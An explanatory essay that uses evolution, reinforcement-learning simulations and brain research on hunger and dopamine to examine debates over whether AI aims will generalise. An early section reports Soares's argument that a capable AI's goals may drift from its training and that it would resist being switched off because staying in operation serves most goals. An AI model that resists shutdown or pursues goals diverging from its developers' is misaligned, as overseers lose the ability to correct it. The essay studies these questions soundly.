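# Innate rewards and drives: how evolution steers human learning, and what AI developers have in its place

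## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

Innate rewards and drives are signals built into the nervous system that mark certain events as good or bad for an animal before it has learned anything about them. For example, pain repels a mouse and rich food attracts it. These signals steer learning but contain no skills themselves. An animal tends to repeat whatever brought a good signal and avoid whatever brought a bad one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses them to explain why people learn social deception while squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the parts of the brain that do the learning have largely the same structure in both. Different species begin with different rewards, so a young squirrel attends to acorns, while a beaver may get a reward for picking up sticks.

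Natural selection produced these signals over many generations by spreading genes that raise fitness, the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves, including copies it leaves through relatives. What an animal learns in its life does not enter its genes. Writers on artificial intelligence call the slower process that shapes a learner the outer loop, and the faster learning that the resulting learner does the inner loop. For humans, the outer loop is natural selection and the inner loop is lifetime learning. For AI models, the outer loop is training, and the inner loop is whatever a trained model learns from the text in front of it or after its release. These terms mean only that one process shapes the other. How far AI training resembles natural selection in other respects is an important point of dispute.

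### Soares's argument

The best-known recent version of the argument from evolution comes from Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI. His argument has four steps:

1. Selection optimised apes for fitness, generation after generation.
2. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, since they could not form the idea.
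3. Their descendants became capable of abstract thought, and their abilities spread to matters that selection had never touched. Humanity reached the moon without first killing off generations of bad rocket engineers.
4. Those descendants can now reason about fitness, and they still do not eat or have sex for its sake. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace the enjoyment of food with a calculation.

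Soares expects AI to repeat the pattern. At some point a system's abilities will start to work far outside the conditions of its training, an event he calls the "sharp left turn", and the good behaviour that training produced will fail to carry over with them. (Researchers call the match between a system's aims and its makers' intentions alignment.)

Soares has a reason for expecting this that does not depend on apes. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so learners with different starting points tend to become competent in similar ways. They have no comparable tendency to arrive at a particular goal, because a competent agent can pursue almost any goal. Competence may even undo earlier training, because a system that reasons well will notice that staying in operation helps with most goals, which works against any trained willingness to let people switch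 it off. Soares sees the same asymmetry in clever people, who are eager to have more accurate beliefs, though hardly any of them want to swap their love of good meals for explicit fitness maximisation.

The argument consists of two claims, that abilities can increase suddenly and that aims will not follow them. The second concerns inborn rewards. It also rests on a single historical case, which Soares describes as the one real example of intelligence being developed. An early commenter under his post asked whether raising a child would count as another.

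Some critics dispute Soares's account. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, points out that human intelligence enormously increased human fitness, so the outcome was a success when measured by fitness. He adds that the historical record shows no species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. This is a fair point about the results so far, though contraception and low birth rates may change them. But it doesn't refute Soares's fourth step, because a population can grow enormously while hardly anyone in it aims at growth. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects to the word "target". If fitness only measures how strongly selection acts, people who ignore it have not missed a target. Sotala concludes that, so far as the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to simply do what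 training selected them for.

### The supervisor in the brain

Another reply is that Soares is right that people do not pursue fitness but has left out a stage. The inborn reward system comes between selection and an adult's wants, and it works throughout life. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, develops this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). He rejects the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then entered the modern one as finished products. Reward signals, together with errors in predicting what the senses will report, train people all their lives.

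The genome fixes this supervisor's instructions before the learner has any experience of the world, though, and selection cannot revise them during the learner's life. As Pope himself notes, evolution does not intervene when a person fails to learn the behaviour that would promote fitness. A parent who sees a child learning the wrong thing can change the lesson, but a circuit that responds to sweetness keeps responding to it whatever the child is learning.

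Reinforcement learning is the theory of how a learner can improve from signals like these. At each moment the learner is in some situation, which the theory calls a state, and it receives a reward, r, a single number that is positive for good outcomes, negative for bad ones and zero most of the time. A primary reward is one that the learner did not have to learn: the genome, or a programmer, fixed it in advance. But many useful actions pay off only later, so the learner also keeps a learned value, V(state), which is its own prediction of the reward still to come. It corrects that prediction by means of the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

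δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(state)

The first two terms are the reward the learner has just received and the further reward it now expects. The last term is what it predicted a moment ago. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learner raises V(state) when δ is positive, which means things have gone better than predicted, and lowers it when δ is negative.

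A child who has never come across an ice-cream van expects no reward when she hears its chime, so V(chime) = 0. In this example, ice cream gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, no further reward follows, and each error moves V(chime) by half the error's size.

| Moment | r | γ V(next state) | V(state) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit: ice cream follows the chime | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Second visit: the same | 10 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
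| After many visits: the chime sounds in a quiet street | 0 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| After many visits: ice cream follows as usual | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After many visits: the van has sold out | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The error on the first visit raises V(chime) from 0 to 5, the error on the second raises it to 7.5, and after many visits it settles near 10. By then the ice cream causes no error, because the child fully expects it. The error now occurs at the chime, which still comes as a surprise because the van keeps no timetable. The child can hardly predict the chime from the quiet street, so the street's value stays at about 0. Brain cells that release the chemical dopamine send out a signal much like δ.

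The chime of an ice-cream van has acquired a value even though no gene specifies it. A small set of primary rewards can likewise give value to any number of things that were absent when humans evolved. Whoever sets the reward r strongly influences the value V, but only indirectly, because V also depends on what the learner encounters.

### Fitness, reward and what a person wants

Distinguishing fitness, reward and desire makes much of the dispute easier to follow. Fitness is a count of gene copies, which no organ in the body measures. Reward is a signal the brain produces in the moment. A person's desires come from learning and thought, and reward shapes them but does not fully account for them.

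Ice cream again shows the gap between fitness and reward. Pope's earlier post, *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that the ancestral environment favoured reward circuitry that led its bearers to seek out good sources of food. Ice cream activates that circuitry, which makes a person who has eaten it more inclined to seek it again. Without the reward the inclination would not grow, so Pope concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. One reader commenting on the post replied that ancestral conditions contained no ice cream, so selection could not penalise eating it, and that an AI in a world unlike its training may likewise find a bad action that nobody thought to leave unrewarded. The reader's argument seems stronger to me. Pope's rule is sound, but it covers only actions that occur while someone is still giving rewards.

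There is also a gap between reward and desire. A mathematician offered a drug that produces the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, would probably refuse it. Proving the hypothesis is not a primary reward for anyone. Curiosity and the wish for admiration may be, and they may have drawn her into mathematics, but she now wants the proof. Another participant in the same discussion described human values as a failure to match the human reward system, repeated billions of times in slightly different learning conditions. "Failure" is a strange word here, since most people would admire the mathematician's refusal. The claim that "humans do not pursue fitness" combines two gaps, one between fitness and reward and another between reward and desire. Because of the second gap, even a developer who wrote exactly the right reward would not know for certain what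 the trained system would come to want.

### Two analogies for AI training

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward circuitry with AI safety in mind, describes two ways of matching the human case to AI.

In the evolution analogy, AI training corresponds to natural selection, the trained model to a human being, and the score that developers train on to fitness. The model's motives correspond to hunger and lust, in that they arose from training without anyone specifying them. The analogy implies that the model's aims are likely to diverge from the score, as human aims diverged from fitness, and that developers are likely to discover this late.

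In the lifetime analogy, AI training corresponds to a person's childhood and education. The developers correspond to the genome because they write the reward function, the rule that determines when r is positive and when it is negative. They can write in a useful drive rather than hope one emerges, so the hard question becomes which rewards would produce a system with good aims. Byrnes prefers this analogy and works on that question, though he allows that it may have no good answer. Evolution needed an enormous amount of trial and error to arrive at workable rewards, but he does not think this shows how hard the task would be for an engineer, because evolution solves even easy problems by trial and error.

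Byrnes prefers the lifetime analogy but is still mostly pessimistic. His *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* compares Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, and traces the disagreement partly to assumptions about how far an AI will act on its own and how closely people will supervise it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he attributes much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to whether they expect future systems to have anything like the "Approval Reward" that is central to almost everyone's life.

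Pope rejects the evolution analogy because evolution puts far more optimisation into the inner loop, learning within a lifetime, than into the outer loop, selection. He estimates that a person's brain, at a conservative two updates a second, goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while selection takes a single step. In most species, death then erases everything the animal has learned, but human culture preserves a fraction of it. If only one part in 10,000 survives, that still leaves about 120,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope thinks this fully explains the jump in human capabilities. To repeat it, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process gets, and let it run without supervision.

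Pope argues that nobody trains AI like that. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. One well-known method did use 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that computation. However, Pope was writing in April 2023, before models that reason at length within a single session became common. Developers choose the ratio of computation between the loops, and they can change it.

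Pope's central claim is about how much evidence the human jump provides. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause sharp left turns, and let E be the human jump. Learning of E multiplies the odds on G by P(E | G) / P(E | not G). On Soares's view, as Pope presents it, the jump would be very unlikely without G, so this ratio is very large and E is strong evidence for G. Pope thinks culture made the jump nearly certain whether or not G is true, so the ratio is about 1 and E is almost no evidence for G.

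The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, tests this by imagining the opposite history. If civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years, and people had consciously worked to maximise their fitness, he argues, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must be some evidence for worry. I think he is right to reject the word "no" in Pope's title. Even if P(E | not G) were as high as a half, the human jump would double the odds on G. His argument does not show that the evidence is strong, and Pope's account of culture gives good reason to think it weak, at least for sudden jumps in ability.

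Mowshowitz's reply is stronger on aims. Pope holds that ancestral and modern people are separate training runs of the same system on different data, so the difference between them doesn't show a trained system going wrong when its surroundings change. Mowshowitz accepts this description but doesn't find it reassuring, because it makes the outcome depend entirely on the details of the inner training, which developers keep changing with each new system. He also observes that fitness has always constrained human culture without keeping it aligned with reproduction, so things can go wrong even under supervision.

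Pope also rejects a revised analogy in which programmers take evolution's place, arguing that a programmer's reasons for choosing a training method have little in common with what leads selection to favour one. He does not object to comparing AI training with lifetime learning, which he thinks is far more informative than comparing it with evolution, though he calls that a very low bar. Others still distrust such reasoning. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies on vague theoretical arguments and illustrates them with lengthy parables and analogies.

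The quickest way to get past the dispute over analogies is to compare the mechanisms in brains and AI systems directly. That means asking what evolution controls in a person's lifetime learning, where that control fails, and what AI developers have in its place.

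## Why selection favours rewards for things other than reproduction

Selection could have built an inborn reward that came only at the birth of each offspring. It would track fitness closely but teach an animal almost nothing, because births are rare and come months or years after the thousands of choices that led to them. In the simplest form of the learning rule from the previous section, the first birth raises the value of only the moment just before it. The second birth raises the value of the moment before that, so after six births the animal has learned about roughly six moments. Discounting makes this worse, because if γ is 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full size. An animal killed by a fox also could not learn from the mistake that led to its death, but pain and fear come early enough for an animal to learn from them.

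A reward that penalises thirst can lead to higher fitness than one based on fitness alone. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) simulated a learner in a small world with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose only when it ate, but it could not eat while thirsty. The study tested 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The useful range of penalties was narrow. Results peaked at 0.04, and some functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the learner did not eat often enough.

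### The best reward for a given learner

Singh and his colleagues turned this idea into a definition, the optimal reward framework. It picks out the best primary reward for a particular learner in a particular range of environments:

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)], where e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

- A is the learner, including its learning method and all its limitations.
- r is a primary reward function, and R is the set of reward functions that A is able to use. R always includes the fitness-based reward, which pays out exactly when fitness goes up.
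- e is one environment, and P is the distribution that says how likely each environment is. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from".
- h is the history of one whole life: everything the learner observes and does when A, using r, lives in e.
- F(h) is the fitness of that finished life, a single number.
- E[ ] is the average over the environments and over the chance events within each life.

Since R contains the fitness-based reward, the best reward in R does at least as well on average. Selection can favour a different reward whenever it does strictly better than the fitness-based one.

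The definition puts one search inside another. The outer search, over rewards, finds whatever holds across all the environments, such as the fact that water helps. The inner search, done by the learner, finds what is true only where the learner lives, such as where the water is.

Even a perfectly successful search over rewards would usually produce a gap between what apes wanted and what selection measured, so the gap alone does not show that something went wrong, as Soares takes it to. But the best reward is guaranteed to be best only for P, so trouble can start in an environment that P leaves out, such as one with ice cream.

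### The Boxes experiment

The clearest demonstration is an experiment in the 2009 paper, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues described in more detail a year later in a longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The world is a 6-by-6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. Two of the four corners hold a box, which gives six possible environments, and the boxes stay in the same place for the learner's whole life. The learner can move, open a box or eat.

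A closed box always contains prey. When the learner opens it, the box stays half-open for one time step, then opens fully and the prey escapes. So the learner has to eat on the next step or get nothing. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to fitness and relieves the learner's hunger for one step.

The reward function could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes, but not on where the learner was. The researchers tried 54,000 such functions. In one condition the learner lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other it lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The researchers compare that empty first half, in extreme form, to a period of play in childhood. These are the rewards that came out best:

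| What the learner senses | Food all life: best reward | Food all life: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sated, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
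| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food is available throughout the learner's life, the best reward function gives it 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, before it has eaten anything. When food comes late, the best reward function still favours opening a box, but this is harder to see because every reward for a hungry learner is negative. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so we can add 0.05 to them all. The reward is then 0 for ordinary hunger, 0.04 for opening a box, and 0.55 for eating with both boxes open, so opening a box gives about a fourteenth of the reward for a meal.

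During the first half, when there is no food, that small reward is the only thing that makes one action better than another. The learner seeks out and opens closed boxes, and so learns where they are and how to reach them. When food appears at step 10,000, it starts eating at close to its full rate. By then, the learner with the fitness-based reward has received −0.01 at every step, whatever it did. It discovers that opening boxes leads to a meal only after food arrives, and its rate of eating climbs slowly from there.

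The best reward also changes how the learner feeds. It is higher for being sated when both boxes are open, so the learner runs back and forth and eats from both. With the fitness-based reward, the learner mostly waits beside one box until it closes, which takes ten steps on average, longer than the trip to the other box. The balance is delicate here too, since learners with some of the 54,000 reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

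In the second experiment in the longer paper, a simulated bird lives in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird cannot see the worm until it is on the same square, and after each meal a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The best reward function gave some weight to eating and much more to actions the bird had not taken recently. Over 10,000 steps, a bird with this reward function ate 408.7 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for a bird moving at random and 1.1 for a bird rewarded only for eating. The bird rewarded only for eating did so badly because it plans from a record of where food has been before. It keeps expecting worms in places it has already emptied, and its reward gives it no reason to look elsewhere.

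Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic motivation, doing something for its own sake, differs only in degree from the ordinary pursuit of food or sex. Sex leads to offspring more directly than play does, but both only predict reproductive success. Their conclusion fits the evidence from animals that curiosity is inborn.

### Why the learner's limits matter

The bird rewarded only for eating would have done well if it could remember which corridors it had already checked. The central claim of *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) is that a separate reward helps because it makes up for something the learner cannot do.

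They tested this by varying one limitation at a time. In the same corridors, with the worm now visible, they let the bird plan a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. The food was never more than 8 steps away. A bird that could not plan behaved randomly whatever its reward, so changing the reward had no effect. A bird that could plan 8 or more steps behaved perfectly when rewarded only for eating, and no other reward could improve on that. At planning depths in between, also rewarding actions not tried recently helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

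Which reward helps also depends on the kind of limitation. In the corridors, a reward for novelty was useful. In another test, the bird could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room in the middle of the grid. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward mainly penalised places where the bird's predictions kept failing, so the bird took the longer route around the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when rewarded only for eating and 0.0903 for the best possible behaviour.

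Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. This is close to true by definition, because such a learner would already find the behaviour that maximises fitness. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, had reached a similar conclusion. They argued that an agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Without that understanding, it would do better if it also valued eating and sex.

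The condition is very demanding. Even a learner that would eventually behave perfectly would gain from a different reward if its life were short, because its early mistakes also affect its fitness. Knowing about evolution doesn't meet the condition either, because someone who understands it still cannot work out which of today's choices will leave the most descendants.

Engineers sometimes add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Later work showed that adding them is equivalent to giving the learner different starting values, which experience eventually overwrites. The effect of such a reward might therefore have worn off before food appeared in the boxes. It also would not help the bird in the corridors, which has to keep exploring all its life.

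### Rewards and learning rules that computers discover

Trying 54,000 reward functions one at a time is feasible only in a tiny world. Machine learning researchers have since found faster ways to search. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) improved the reward step by step during the agent's life. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) extended the approach from agents that plan to agents that learn.

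Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, came closest to the evolutionary set-up. Each simulated life began with an agent that behaved randomly, and only the reward function, a neural network that took the agent's entire history as input, was passed on to the next life. To improve this network, the researchers calculated how a small change in the reward would have changed what the agent learned, how that would have changed its actions, and how well those actions turned out over the life. Doing this through thousands of updates was impractical, so they did it for only a few and used a second network to estimate the rest. This method uses more information than natural selection does, because it calculates which way to adjust the reward, while selection depends only on which animals left more copies of their genes.

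The learned reward produced curiosity, although nobody had programmed it in. In one world the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for all 200 attempts of its life. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, then stopped encouraging exploration. Standard novelty bonuses kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal. In another world the values of two objects swapped at regular intervals. A few attempts before each swap, the learned reward began to discourage the agent from choosing the object it favoured, so the agent adapted quickly.

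The researchers also compared passing on a reward with passing on a skill. RL², a rival method that transfers a trained way of behaving, did better in the original worlds because its agents could act well from the start. But when the researchers reversed the meaning of the movement commands, the inherited skills worked badly. The learned reward still worked, because it depended on what happened in the world and not on which command produced it. It also worked for agents that used a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing "what" to strive for and knowing "how" to behave. This suggests one advantage of inheriting wants, which can remain useful when the body or the surroundings change. The researchers do not claim that rewards are generally a better way to store knowledge.

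Other work applies the outer search to the learning rule itself, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the agent. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) found a rule by training only on toy worlds, and agents using it then played Atari games with some success. The follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), used far more complex environments. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, reports that one version, Disco57, averaged 13.86 on Atari over the middle half of its results and beat earlier hand-designed rules. Disco57 also worked on games not used in the search, and Disco103, a version found using more varied environments, was stronger still. The rule has the agent make predictions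 whose meaning nobody specified, and Oh and colleagues found that some of them anticipated large rewards and how varied the agent's future behaviour would be.

People still chose the reward in this work, so the work bears more on how selection could have shaped learning mechanisms than on how it chose the drives. The scale is also much larger than in the Boxes world. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure at a smaller scale, a single agent's life in the original lasted between 20 million and 200 million steps. The smaller version still took about 616 hours of graphics-processor time.

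Here too, the result of a search depends on the tasks used in the search. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 in tasks where several learners adapt to one another, and its performance depended on the type of task. Changing the partners or giving a larger network to the hand-designed algorithm it was compared with did not remove that dependence. Tuning Disco103's settings made almost no difference.

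### From grid worlds to animals

These experiments show that a reward for something other than fitness can produce more fitness. They cannot show how often this happened in evolution, because the experimenters chose the worlds. In the Boxes study, they set the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would work better than waiting. They also chose which features the reward could depend on, including box status. Some of the benefit came from a quirk of the learner, whose initial value estimates were near zero. Mildly negative rewards lowered its estimates for whatever it had tried, which pushed it towards whatever it had not. Nobody knows whether the brain has a similar quirk.

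In one respect, the simulations understate the advantage of rewarding things other than reproduction. They measured fitness by counting meals, so even the fitness-based reward came far more often than births do. A real animal rewarded only for reproducing would have much less to learn from.

Exhaustive search is also a poor model of natural selection. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, partly addressed this by repeating the food-and-water task with genetic programming, in which small programs vary and the better ones supply the next generation. The evolved rewards beat the best from the original search, and adding irrelevant variables slowed progress only a little. But Niekum could test each program across many environments, while a real animal lives once, and luck can easily outweigh a small advantage in its reward system.

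The simulations also leave out inborn skill, because every learner starts from near-random behaviour. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so genomes clearly pass on some skills as well as rewards.

The largest omission in the Boxes world is the need to detect the event being rewarded. The program gives the reward function a variable that is true when a box is half-open. A genome must instead encode a circuit that picks out the right event from raw light, sound and touch, in an animal that has not yet learned what a box is.

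## The hardwired circuits that teach the rest of the brain

In Steven Byrnes's account, the brain has a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired and supplies drives, reflexes and reward signals. It contains the detectors that inborn rewards depend on. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Byrnes calls the rest the learning subsystem because it acquires its content from experience. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain.

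On this account, each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. The visual cortex learns to recognise hawks, but which of its neurons will represent them is not fixed in advance, so the genome cannot connect those neurons to an escape response. The superior colliculus, a separate visual centre in the brainstem, solves this problem with cruder detectors. According to Asterisk, it responds to motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. A mouse will flee from a dark shape expanding overhead without having learned to.

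The ancestor of all vertebrates already had both hardwired circuits and the parts of the brain they teach, and fruit flies have their own learning centre, the mushroom body. The division therefore does not depend on age, though it resembles the popular idea of an old "lizard brain" underneath a newer rational one.

### What the cell atlases measured

The main anatomical evidence for the division comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, bases its case on recent atlases of the mouse brain. To make such an atlas, researchers record which genes are active in millions of individual cells, then group cells with similar gene activity into clusters. Each cluster counts as one cell type.

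Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about 4.0 million cells into 5,322 clusters, 98% of them neuronal. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The cortex and its close relatives, which have 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major structure, had only an intermediate number. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, used different methods on about 4.4 million cell nuclei and found 4,998 clusters. They also counted the types needed to account for 95% of the mapped locations in each small structure. The midbrain needed the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are parts of the hindbrain.

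The same pattern may hold in people. According to *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain*, an atlas of the adult human brain contains a very diverse group of cells called "splatter neurons", which are most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain and least common in the forebrain regions that include the cortex.

The number of cell types counted depends partly on when researchers stop splitting clusters. Langlieb and colleagues stopped when two groups no longer differed in at least three marker genes, and a stricter rule would have given fewer types. But two teams using different methods found the most types in the same regions, so the ranking of regions is fairly secure.

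What the ranking means is a matter of interpretation. Chen and Macosko propose that the two subsystems grow in different ways, which they express as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)^b

The number of cell types in each subsystem scales with its number of neurons raised to a power b. For the learning subsystem, b is well below 1, because the cortex grows by adding copies of the same units. For the steering subsystem, b is estimated to be above 1, because each new drive or reflex needs its own specialised cells. If the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem. An exponent above 1 cannot hold indefinitely, since no region can have more types than neurons. The counts also come from different regions within one species, so they are only indirect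 evidence about how brains grew over evolution.

Two findings in the atlas by Yao and colleagues fit the proposal less well. First, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have more clusters than the cortex, but these clusters differ from one another much less than cortical clusters do. Second, a single cortical area often contains more clusters than a single nucleus (a compact group of neurons) in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Much of the diversity in these deep regions comes from their many small nuclei, each with a few clusters of its own.

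The two groups also give nearly opposite evolutionary explanations, neither of which follows from the counts alone. Chen and Macosko think there is continuing pressure to add new cell types to the steering subsystem, while the number of types in the learning subsystem has stayed about the same. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower part of the brain, which supports survival, has changed little and that the upper part has diversified faster.

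The largest gap in the argument is the step from many cell types to many rewards. Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem the organism's reward function, and some of their evidence supports this well. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells produces thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation, and electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made human patients feel despair or shame. But they use swallowing to illustrate why these regions need so many specialised cells. Swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without food entering the airway, and a circuit can control this without teaching the cortex anything. Nobody knows what share of the thousands of cell types in these regions produces teaching signals, so the count is weak evidence of how many rewards evolution specified.

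The preprint is also not an independent check on Byrnes, because its authors thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. Both also worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues.

The cortex may also have more built in than the division allows. Counting cell types cannot settle this, because two areas with the same types can still be wired differently from the start. Wiesel and Hubel found in the 1970s that monkeys without visual experience already had an orderly arrangement of cortical neurons tuned to edges at different angles. However, the eyes send spontaneous activity to the brain before birth, and the cortex may learn from it. Chen and Macosko also allow that evolution has adjusted the learning procedure in different cortical areas to suit different kinds of input. The genome seems to supply more than a blank network, though most of the cortex's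 detailed content probably comes from experience. Inborn teaching signals would still matter if the cortex were partly organised at birth.

### Hunger, from the blood to the brain

Researchers can trace hunger further than most drives, from signals in the blood to a learned liking for particular foods. Leptin levels reflect stored fat, insulin levels reflect available carbohydrate, and ghrelin rises as the body needs food. These three hormones act on the arcuate nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that contains the AgRP neurons, named for a protein they release.

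AgRP neurons become much more active when an animal goes without food. If researchers switch them on in a mouse that has just eaten, the mouse eats voraciously. However, these neurons are probably not the only cause of eating. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that destroying them in adult mice reduces eating in some experiments, stops it in a few, and has no such effect in others.

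Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found evidence that AgRP neurons drive eating by making hunger so unpleasant that an animal learns to end it, rather than by making food more attractive. Mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons, and they came to prefer flavours and places that had accompanied the silencing of these neurons. They also learned to avoid activation of neurons that promote thirst. On this reading, a hungry mouse learns to like a food because eating it turns off something unpleasant.

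*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* puts a similar idea into mathematical form. Let H be the body's current energy level, H* the level it needs, and D(H) the size of the drive, which grows as H falls further below H*. The reward for a meal is the amount by which it shrinks the drive:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

Suppose the drive D is the square of the shortfall from the setpoint H*, H* is 100, and a meal adds 10. For an animal at 60, the meal reduces the drive from 1,600 to 900, a reward of 700. For an animal at 90, the same meal reduces the drive from 100 to 0, a reward of only 100. The genome does not have to specify a separate reward for every food and every degree of hunger, because one rule about shortfalls covers all of them.

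The sight or smell of food quiets AgRP neurons within seconds, often before the mouse takes a bite, so it is hard to see how they could keep a meal going. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, tested whether the neurons' activity before a meal might be enough to keep the mouse eating. They stimulated the neurons for an hour in well-fed mice with no food available, then stopped and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a 30-minute wait between the stimulation and the food weakened the effect only modestly. Mice stimulated beforehand also worked for food, averaging 223 presses on a lever that delivered pellets and 28 on a lever that did nothing.

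The same procedure failed for thirst. Stimulating thirst neurons made mice drink heavily while the stimulation lasted, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking. Even two closely related drives work differently in detail, so findings about hunger can't be assumed to hold for other drives.

Chen and colleagues also disagreed with Betley and colleagues about what the signal is like for the mouse, concluding that AgRP activity makes food more rewarding and is itself positively reinforcing. Later work on dopamine could reconcile the two results.

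### Dopamine and the prediction error

The standard account of dopamine comes from a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, who compared recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the learning rule introduced earlier. When a monkey received a drop of juice without warning, the neurons fired a burst. After a light or tone had preceded the juice many times, they fired at the cue, and the juice no longer changed their activity. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fired below their normal rate at about the time it was due. δ follows the same pattern in the ice-cream example.

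Dopamine neurons send this signal widely, including to the striatum, where it can make the animal more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. But the theory does not explain how a primary reward such as food gets its value, or why that value changes with hunger.

In the 2026 preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, while activating AgRP neurons. The overall dopamine level did not rise when no food was present, but the dopamine response to food was far larger than usual. Activating the neurons did not amplify the response to other rewards, and it reduced the response to cocaine. The response to an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and grew substantially once the mice had experience with it. This suggests that hunger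 mostly amplifies a value the animal has already learned.

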